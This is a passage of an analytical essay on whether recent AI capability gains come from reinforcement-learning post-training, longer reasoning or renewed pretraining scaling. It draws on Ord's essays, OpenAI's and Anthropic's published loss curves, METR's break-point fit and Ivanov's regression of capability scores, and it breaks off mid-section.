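The strong version of the view is that shaping replaces scale, so a developer with well-chosen problems and good feedback no longer needs ever larger training runs. The weak version is that further effort improves capability most when it goes into shaping.

Silver and Sutton come closest to the strong version of this view, but they want to replace human data. Their programme would still use enormous amounts of computation, as a hundred million machine-made proofs suggest. Sutskever's remark about a further hundredfold increase in scale also seems to support the strong version, but he later clarified that current scaling would keep bringing improvements, although something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

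Most of the others hold the weak version. Kourabi and Patel say that pretraining isn't dead. They credit it with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google, and they expected OpenAI to progress faster now that it had fixed its pretraining problems. Karpathy described labs in 2025 as working through an "overhang", a stock of improvements that had built up because nobody had yet pushed this stage of training hard. Such a stock eventually runs out. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, also treated RL as the main development of the year, saying that scaling still worked at the start of 2025 but had hardly changed what models were like to use.

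Developers' decisions also fit the weak version. DeepSeek more than doubled its pretraining text between V3 and V4 while also training separate RL specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says Cursor found that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of later RL. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. It would have little reason to do so if good training problems had made the base model unimportant.

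### What spending can prove

Labs' spending shows what they believe will work, but it is limited evidence that they are right. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis's *Scaling Laws* defended scaling partly by citing the billions that companies were committing to data centres. By that reasoning, spending on data centres supports the case for scale as much as spending on RL environments supports the case for shaped training. Labs' bets deserve some weight because labs have private results that outsiders lack, but they also watch each other closely and can all make the same mistake.

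A growing RL budget may even reflect inefficiency. In 2025, a reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before a grader told it whether its answer was right. That grade provides at most one bit of information for the whole attempt, while pretraining provides about 3 bits per token, or roughly 30,000 times as much over the same number of tokens. For tasks that take a million tokens, Ord puts the gap at around a million times. He cautions that these figures are only upper limits on what a model can learn, and that knowing whether a task succeeded may be worth far more than a bit of information about someone's choice of words. But a method that needs so much computation for each piece of feedback will take a large share of the budget even if it contributes modestly to capability.

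Labs may also be improving test scores more than general ability. Sutskever suspects that teams design RL environments with public benchmarks in mind. He compares the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, beats nearly everyone, and then has a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours. Ord has a similar worry because the most impressive RL results are in the subjects labs chose to train on. He points out that DeepMind's superhuman Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child.

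Composer 1.5 offers better evidence than any budget, because Cursor kept the pretrained model the same and increased RL twentyfold. Scores on the company's internal coding benchmark kept rising. But Cursor varied the amount of RL, so the result also fits the view that scale drives capability. OpenAI's 18 months on one base model are even harder to interpret. Kourabi and Patel expect that the company also trained its models on perhaps 5 to 10 trillion more tokens of next-token prediction during that time, about a third to two-thirds of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

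## The view that reinforcement learning mostly pays for longer thinking

Toby Ord disagrees with both camps. He thinks the rapid growth of pretraining runs stalled after GPT-4, and that RL needs too much compute to take its place for long. In his account, RL's most important effect has been to let models make good use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer. He made this case in three essays in September and October 2025, which cover how little information RL gives a model, where the gains of the first reasoning models came from, and how fast those gains grow with compute.

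### One bit from a million tokens

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord guesses that o3 needed about a million tokens for the hardest tasks it could complete half the time, which take a person about an hour and a half. If a model spends a million tokens on a programming task, and a grader then runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail, that result provides at most one bit of information. The table compares this with pretraining on the same number of tokens, for a model with 100 billion parameters.

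| | Pretraining on a million tokens | RL on one million-token attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Results to learn from | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Information in each | about 3 bits | at most 1 bit |
| Total information | about 3 million bits | at most 1 bit |
| Operations | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁷ or more |

This is the source of Ord's millionfold gap, which is probably wider in practice. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a model has to write its own attempts one token at a time, which uses chips much less efficiently than reading existing text.

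Developers can narrow the gap by giving partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Process supervision could do more, since a grader that marks each of a thousand steps as right or wrong provides up to a thousand bits.

But, as Ord concedes, a small amount of information can be very valuable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 200 steps, with 8,192 attempts per step. If each attempt was graded only as right or wrong, the whole run provided at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. The model's mathematics scores still rose. It had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and it takes few bits to indicate which of its existing methods it should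 use more often.

Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. When DeepMind trained systems to play Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, so users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that the developers hadn't known about. Ord expects RL to produce fewer unexpected abilities.

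The evidence on this is mixed. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, found that reasoning models improved on their non-reasoning counterparts on all but about 10% of benchmarks. This may overstate how broad the progress is because, as Ho and Berg warn, benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that are easy to check, where reasoning models do best. Cheng and colleagues gave two models from different families the same mathematics training, and on many other kinds of task one improved while the other got worse.

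### What OpenAI's charts imply about cost

The amount of information RL gets from each attempt doesn't determine how quickly its returns diminish. If RL always needed a million times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep, so the slope has to be measured from performance data.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) draws on two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Both show the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but a November revision of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, cites a later version of the chart which confirms that each axis covers a hundredfold increase.

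| Compute increased 100 times | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | about 33% | about 66% | about 17 points |
| Inference | about 20% | about 80% | about 30 points |

The RL slope is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or, by Ord's estimate, 10,000 times the RL compute. The second figure is rounded up from the roughly 4,300 times that the RL row implies. A later OpenAI chart, in which accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3, implies about 7,400 times. These differences hardly affect the argument.

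Other comparisons fit the pattern. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 reached o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 then matched o3 with about a third of o3's tokens on two more benchmarks. Ord takes this as a sign of another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't published the amount, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the slope.

Ord's comparison with pretraining is much less certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching such a step through inference would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord's estimate for RL squares that figure to get a millionfold increase, which also squares any error in it. If the inference figure were 300 instead of 1,000, the RL figure would fall from a million to 90,000.

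The slope may also depend on how developers run RL. Models tend to write longer attempts as training goes on. If attempt length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope by itself. Limiting the length might make the slope steeper.

RL's poor scaling slope mattered little while RL was a tiny part of the budget. Each row of the next table lists a change that, by Ord's figures, improves performance by roughly as much as tripling the length of the model's reasoning.

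| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds almost nothing to total training compute, while the last takes nearly ten times as much compute as the whole of training before it. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its model Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. In October he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase, and in November he allowed that a hundredfold increase might bring a second. He estimated that a jump as large as those between GPT generations would take a million times Grok 4's training compute and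 five years of the world's electricity.

Some developers probably had more room to scale up post-training than this suggests. DeepSeek and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, Alibaba were still using far less compute for post-training than for pretraining, so their next tenfold increase would have been fairly cheap.

### Do the returns to RL run out?

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Ord presumes that the straight lines in OpenAI's charts are the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this shape with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip. Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 of them, and every 100 steps measured the model's average pass rate on these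 over 16 attempts each. It then fitted this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

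These curves rise much faster than Ord's line. In one set of tests, the team's recommended method had a B of about 2, which means that going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. But the fitted ceiling was a pass rate of about 61%, which limited the possible gain. A run could therefore make most of its progress quickly and then get almost nothing from further training. The two estimates don't directly conflict, because Ord's 10,000-fold figure covers a rise in absolute accuracy on a public exam.

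What a developer can do about the ceiling matters more, and several changes raised it:

- Doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the method. It made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the team had added its other improvements.
- Raising the length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score.
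- A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

The length result supports Ord, since RL achieved more when the model could think for longer. The model size result supports the view that scale is still the main driver. The precision result suggests that some of RL's apparent inefficiency came from fixable engineering problems. A slope measured on OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025 can't rule that out.

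Work from 2026 hasn't settled the shape of the curve. Cheng and colleagues found that an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fitted the first 200 steps of two runs almost perfectly. They then extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Meta has reported straight-line gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark, according to the same paper. The extended runs are also a limited test, because the dispute is about compute increases of 100 times or more.

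The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing programs at Google DeepMind for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, but an Elo rating, based on how often one program outscored another, rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and allowed predictions up to 100 times beyond the smaller runs. These programs are not language models, but AIME also has a measurement problem, because percentage scores have to flatten near the top even if the model keeps improving at the same rate.

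### Better training or longer answers?

When a developer turns a base model into a reasoning model, the model gets more training and also writes much more before answering. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effects of these two changes.

They first estimated how much more pretraining compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within a family of models, then read off the compute that corresponded to the reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1. The central estimate for Anthropic's models was about ten times, with a range from one to 100.

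Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. They assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They attributed the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking to training, and the further improvement with extended thinking to longer reasoning. The two contributions were about equal. If the total gain was equivalent to using ten times the compute, each contribution was equivalent to using about 3.2 times the compute.

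Ord objected that the first part also includes the effect of longer answers. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, as Ho and Berg had noted. To compare the models at equal length, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it used, drew a line through them, and measured how far the older model fell below that line. He counted only this gap as the effect of training, and attributed the rest to answers up to 30 times longer.

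| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The last row probably overstates the effect of length. The older model scored close to zero on that test, where a curve would fit better than a straight line. Ord says the gain from longer answers remains much larger with any reasonable curve.

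Ord's method is a better way to measure the effect of training at a fixed length, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on RL. On MATH, the trained model gained 6 points with short answers and 34 with long ones. Neither analysis shows what the older model would have scored if it had also written 30 times as much. If it would have gained nothing, RL was necessary for all 34 points, but if it would have gained 28, RL was responsible for only 6. Ord accepts that RL made the longer reasoning productive, which suggests that the truth is nearer the first case than his percentages imply.

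In February 2026, Peter, a commenter on Ord's essay, raised the related problem that comparisons between public models mix the effects of RL with changes to the base model and to how people run the tests. One generation of models therefore can't establish a general law. Later generations also complicate Ord's conclusion. In his own comparison, o3 needed only a third of o1's tokens to reach the same score, so more training had reduced the amount of thinking required.

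### Who pays, and how often

The split matters for forecasts because developers pay for training once but for longer answers every time a model is used. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, while their best results required about 30 times as much inference compute. The leading developers were already spending more on running models than on training them.

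Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and $2 billion a year on answering users. It can get the same improvement from ten times as much RL or from answers three times as long. The longer answers would add $4 billion a year. The cost of the extra RL depends on how much RL the developer has already done.

| RL compute before the increase | Extra training cost, paid once | Extra cost of longer answers |
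|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | about $90 million | $4 billion a year |
| Equal to pretraining | $4.5 billion | $4 billion a year |

In the first case, RL is clearly cheaper. In the second, it is cheaper only if the developer keeps the model in use for more than about 14 months, and developers replace many models sooner than that. A company with more users would find RL worthwhile for longer. A poor slope therefore means that scaling RL eventually becomes as expensive as the alternative, not that developers should stop scaling it.

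If progress comes mostly from longer answers, a benchmark record shows what a model can do at a certain price per answer. Someone forecasting AI's effect on translation, for example, needs to know that price as well as the score. Another commenter, titotal, asked whether a translation agency would pay four times as much for half as many errors if a person still had to check the result.

The price need not stay high, though. As Peter pointed out, a developer can collect a model's long answers, keep the ones that pass a check, and train the next model to produce similar results with less reasoning. Part of the recurring expense of using the model then becomes a training cost. How much of the benefit survives has to be measured, and Ord's comparison of a single pair of Anthropic models isn't enough to determine it.

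Ord concluded that compute would bring less progress than many people expected and that forecasts of advanced AI should move later. So far, overall progress hasn't slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose 24 points in the 29 months between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5, then 12 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. This is stronger evidence against Ord's forecast than against his analysis of RL, because the index combines every source of improvement.

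## Whether pretraining has stopped paying

Ord's argument starts from the claim that pretraining stalled after GPT-4. People who say this can mean three different things, which Ord keeps apart:

- The scaling law has failed, so models trained with more compute have a higher loss than the formula predicts.
- Developers are no longer increasing their pretraining compute as fast as before.
- Each tenfold increase in compute brings less practical benefit than it used to.

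Ord estimates that pretraining now contributes about half as much to the pace of AI progress as it did before GPT-4. He thinks the yearly increase in pretraining compute for leading models fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also thinks each tenfold increase became less valuable, possibly because labs had already trained on all the books and had only things like Reddit comments left to add. He doesn't claim that the law has failed, and says he wouldn't be surprised if the curve had no kink at all.

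Ord's criticism is about progress from adding more chips. If researchers find a way to train a better base model on the same chips, he counts that as progress in pretraining but not as scaling.

Until recently, outsiders had little data to test any of this because labs rarely publish their losses. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs within two weeks of each other in late 2026.

### OpenAI's loss record

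On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, accepting that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training, so a model couldn't score well by memorizing it.

The table combines values from two summaries, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of Anthropic's reply. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token.

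| Model | Loss of its base model | Typical probability | What Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | Step-by-step reasoning becomes productive |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 46.8% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | "Further transformative capabilities" (a forecast) |

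The loss of OpenAI's base models on code fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had a similar loss. Yet over that period OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, use tools and solve much harder problems.

The near-identical values for GPT-4o and o3 also support Kourabi and Patel's report that OpenAI built its flagship models on one base model for 18 months. If so, the flat stretch is weak evidence of what larger pretraining runs would have achieved, because OpenAI wasn't basing its main products on such runs. The flat stretch fits the claim that pretraining compute stopped growing quickly much better than the claim that the scaling law failed.

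The loss began to fall again in 2026. Longer thinking can't be the reason, since OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news. The cause must be a change in pretraining or in how the loss was measured.

### What GPT-4.5 shows

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the only model from the flat years to test a larger pretraining run. Ord cites an estimate that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI was disappointed with it and soon withdrew it, and many people took this as a sign that scaling had stopped working.

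GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 below GPT-4's. The 2020 scaling law, in which ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, predicts a fall of 0.10. For the same increase, the Chinchilla formula predicts a fall of 0.072 starting from Chinchilla's own compute, and 0.036 starting from a hundred times that. The actual fall was far smaller than the 2020 law predicts but close to the lower Chinchilla figure. The comparison is rough, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to different text, but it gives no strong reason to think that the Chinchilla formula no longer holds.

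People may also have expected too much of GPT-4.5, which increased compute by only half as many orders of magnitude as earlier GPT generations did.

GPT-4.5 is better evidence that a tenfold increase had become a poor use of money. oaoage reports that it scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, ten points above GPT-4o but twelve below o3. A developer with both options would have spent its next dollar on reasoning, and a very large model also costs more each time someone uses it. Ord thinks this running cost is part of why pretraining stalled, but it can matter less as chips improve. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year after GPT-4.5, has a similar loss.

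Ord's second example is xAI. By his account, it scaled pretraining further than anyone, yet around the start of 2026 its model was only about the fifth best. This shows that compute doesn't guarantee a leading model. It is weaker evidence about how much the compute helped, because xAI's data, methods and post-training also differed from its rivals'.

### The break in February 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, published an analysis of the 13 models in the series. They fitted two straight lines to loss over time, joined at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

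The date matches the release history. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, and Don't Worry About the Vase says pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. The size of the fall is also consistent with OpenAI's other figures. At 0.156 a year, loss would fall by about 0.12 in nine months, enough to go from 0.90 to 0.78. OpenAI says its loss is now below 0.8.

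The factor of seven is less certain than the fall itself. The fit estimates four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) from at most 13 points, and the second slope covers only nine months. The earlier slope also averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, in 2022, and GPT-4, in March 2023, at least about half the 2026 rate, before the long plateau began. Progress in 2026 was many times faster than during the plateau, but perhaps not much faster than before it.

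Some of the fall in loss in early 2026 only brought OpenAI's newer models back to a level that GPT-4.5 had reached a year before. If we count only new record lows, loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by about 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76. The decline still sped up, but by a factor of about four.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of its four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, in the middle of OpenAI's plateau and well before the return of pretraining. That return therefore can't have started the acceleration, though it may have helped sustain it.

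### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time but has flat stretches. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss. This supports Ho and Berg's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with more post-training.

The loss values on the two companies' curves can't be compared to see who is ahead, because each company tests its models on its own code. Repetitive configuration files, for example, are easier to predict than unusual research code. A company with a more predictable codebase would report a lower loss even if its models were no better.

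Models also split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits 1,000 characters of code into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225. A second model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 225 longer tokens has the same total loss but an average of 1.00. It looks worse only because the total is divided by fewer tokens.

oaoage says that the slopes can still be compared. Even that holds only approximately. If both models improved enough to cut their totals by 25, the first would report a fall of 0.100 and the second a fall of 0.111. The timing of a bend in the curve is safer to compare than its steepness, because neither the choice of code nor the length of the tokens would move it, as long as the company keeps both fixed.

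### Could the fall be an artefact?

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in Don't Worry About the Vase that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, which makes the average loss less precise. If individual token losses have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.02, about as much as a year's progress before 2026. With a million tokens it would be 0.002, the same as the gap between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI tests every model on the same tokens, so some of this error cancels in comparisons between models. Noise could easily hide small changes on the plateau, but it is unlikely to produce a fall of 0.12 that continues over several models. A small sample may still be unrepresentative of code in general, and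 nobody outside OpenAI can check.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used about 200,000. A larger vocabulary tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token even when the predictions are equally good. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

If it didn't, the chart understates progress in the middle years. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 3% fewer tokens for the test code. Measured per GPT-4 token, GPT-4o's loss would then be 0.877 instead of 0.904, and GPT-4.5's would be 0.850 instead of 0.876. The plateau would begin lower, and GPT-4.5's improvement on GPT-4 would grow from 0.034 to 0.060. But this change came in 2024 and raised the reported loss, so it can't explain a fall in 2026. To produce that fall, OpenAI would have had to switch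 again, to a tokenizer that used about 15% more tokens for the same code.

The most plausible objection is that the test text may favor newer models. These train with more focus on code, as Ivanov notes in discussing a criticism by Ord, so they would do better on a test made only of code even if they had become no better at predicting anything else.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If only the code in the training text helps a model predict code, doubling the amount of code would reduce the text penalty by about 18%. For a model with 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens, the penalty would fall by about 0.015, an eighth of what needs explaining. Code that closely resembled OpenAI's own might reduce it considerably more, and excluding the exact test files from training doesn't exclude similar ones.

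Ivanov has some direct evidence from 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured their base models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training cutoffs, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and his main result changed little with the choice of mix. He concluded that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

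This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Models that are good at predicting code also tend to be good at predicting prose. But Ivanov's models came from developers other than OpenAI, and we can't tell from his data whether OpenAI's loss on prose also began to fall quickly in February 2026. Results on individual datasets within his mixes also didn't always agree as closely as results on the mixes did.

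OpenAI could settle this by publishing its losses on several kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Paloma* for reporting language models' losses this way, because a held-out collection mixes many kinds of language and a single average hides how well a model fits each of them. Their benchmark covers 546 domains.

### Delayed research and unused compute

If the fall is real, it could mark either a new rate of progress or the clearing of a backlog. gw (2026) argued for the backlog in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. gw wrote that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In about March 2026, close to METR's break, OpenAI had a new model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

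In this account, OpenAI first fixed its problems with pretraining and then applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated. It also had far more compute than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could then do several larger runs in quick succession. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guessed that five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest runs take three to four months, so there was enough time for a new run.

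gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It has one point strongly in its favour, which is that Kourabi and Patel predicted faster progress at OpenAI for much the same reason in January 2026, before the break.

The rival explanation is that AI has made researchers much more productive, in which case the faster rate could last or even increase. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd weighed both kinds of explanation for a burst of progress at Anthropic. One possibility was a jump in model size. Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it might be about five times larger. A developer can't repeat a jump that big every few months. Another possibility was that AI had let Anthropic's researchers make progress three times as fast. Todd found the jump in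 size more plausible but couldn't rule out the speedup from AI.

The choice greatly affects forecasts. If OpenAI was clearing a backlog, the fairest estimate of its underlying pace is the average over the whole period. Loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026, or about 0.04 a year.

| Assumed rate | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's rate before the break | 0.022 | 2.7 to 3.6 years |
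| Average since GPT-4 | 0.041 | 1.5 to 2 years |
| METR's rate after the break | 0.156 | 5 to 6 months |

Pachocki thinks many more fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If the backlog theory is right, the curve should flatten before then unless researchers find something new.

But if the backlog theory is right, and the loss of OpenAI's models fell as soon as the company applied its research and used its compute, then pretraining could have produced gains during the plateau too. Ord allowed for this when he said that the slump might be temporary.

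### Loss against date, not compute

The biggest limitation of OpenAI's chart is that it plots loss against dates, and OpenAI's post gives outsiders no way to plot it against parameters, tokens or compute. The drop in loss in 2026 shows that OpenAI's base models got better at predicting the company's code, but not whether larger models or training on more text caused the improvement.

A better architecture could have the same effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so a developer can add parameters without increasing compute in proportion. Cleaner or better-chosen training text, more stable training, or fixing a bug could also lower the loss. Magic's fiftyfold saving shows how large such efficiency gains can be.

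We can use GPT-4.5 to estimate roughly how much of the fall could be due to compute, assuming that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss as much as GPT-4.5's did and that OpenAI's largest pretraining run has grown thirtyfold since GPT-4. The thirtyfold figure is illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published the real one. The last column repeats the calculation with the 3% tokenizer correction.

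| | As published | With tokenizer correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Fall per tenfold increase in compute | 0.034 | 0.060 |
| Fall explained by 30 times the compute | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Compute needed to explain the whole fall | 26,000 times GPT-4's | 700 times GPT-4's |

On these assumptions, extra compute accounts for a third to a half of the improvement, and better methods or data account for the rest. The estimate depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. If its training run went badly, a tenfold increase in compute would normally add more than 0.034, and compute would account for a larger share. But GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4 and presumably also benefited from better methods, which would make the effect of compute alone smaller.

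Raschka has asked for a plot of loss against training compute, which would help separate these explanations. If the 2026 models fell on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI would have improved its base models mainly by using more compute. If they fell well below that curve, OpenAI would have found a better way to train them.

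## How much of the recent gain came after pretraining

Because OpenAI's loss has plateaued, it is possible to measure what later training adds. If a company's base models stay the same while its finished models improve, the gains must come from post-training, longer answers or better tools.

### Models with the same base

The usual example is GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica repeated these scores without naming the index. They come from Kaplan's post of 4 December 2026, and oaoage's copy of its table labels them AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. On Epoch AI's public index, the two models score 129 and 147, a gap of 18 points instead of 22. The two indexes differ by less than a point on o1 (142.5 and 142.7) and GPT-4.5 (137 and 137.6).

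Kourabi and Patel reported that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share one base model. These losses don't prove that, because two different base models can predict text equally well. The losses for GPT-4o and o1 match to three decimal places, which fits a shared base. The loss for o3 is 0.002 lower. If that difference isn't just rounding, o3's base differs slightly, because testing one model twice on the same text gives the same loss. A little extra next-token training would explain the difference.

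Other companies provide similar pairs. The last column gives the time horizon measured by METR, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time.

| Pair | Reason to treat the bases as equal | Months apart | ECI gain | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | Nearly equal loss | 11 | 18 | 9 → 91 |
| Claude 3.5 → 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal loss | 8 | 12 | 19 → 56 |
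| Grok 3 → Grok 4 | Epoch AI's reading of an xAI slide | 3 | 8 | no figure for Grok 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base | 1 | 7 | 18 → 27 |

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 offer the cleanest comparison. Epoch AI estimates that R1's additional training took about 19% as much compute as V3's pretraining. An update three months after V3's release raised its score by four points without adding R1's long reasoning.

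Three of these pairs compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model, and each company switches from one to the other only once. So the pairs show that training after pretraining can add a lot, but not how much of each year's progress comes from it.

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, still had a loss similar to GPT-4's, but it scores 153, about 24 points above GPT-4o. That is a gain of 15.5 points a year over 19 months, about as fast as the whole frontier was moving. Because lower loss contributed almost nothing, nearly all of the progress in OpenAI's main models over that period came after pretraining.

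This is partly because OpenAI chose not to base its main products on larger pretraining runs, so it doesn't show that better pretraining had stopped helping.

### Ivanov's regression

To estimate the share for a wider group, Ivanov collected every open-weight reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base model. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was too large for his machine. The other 19 came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a linear formula to their scores, using each base model's loss and each finished model's release date:

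ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date in years

Here *b* measures how much a lower loss raises scores among models released at the same time, and *c* measures how much being released a year later raises scores among models with the same loss. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). The estimate for *c* is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

Ivanov then used Epoch AI's method to estimate that the best open-weight models had improved by 13.3 points a year overall (90% interval: 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%). On this estimate, about half of the progress would have happened even if base models had stopped improving.

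Small changes to the method had little effect on the estimate. Larger changes, such as using models from only one lab, sometimes moved it more, but the error bars always included 52%.

The estimate could be too high or too low:

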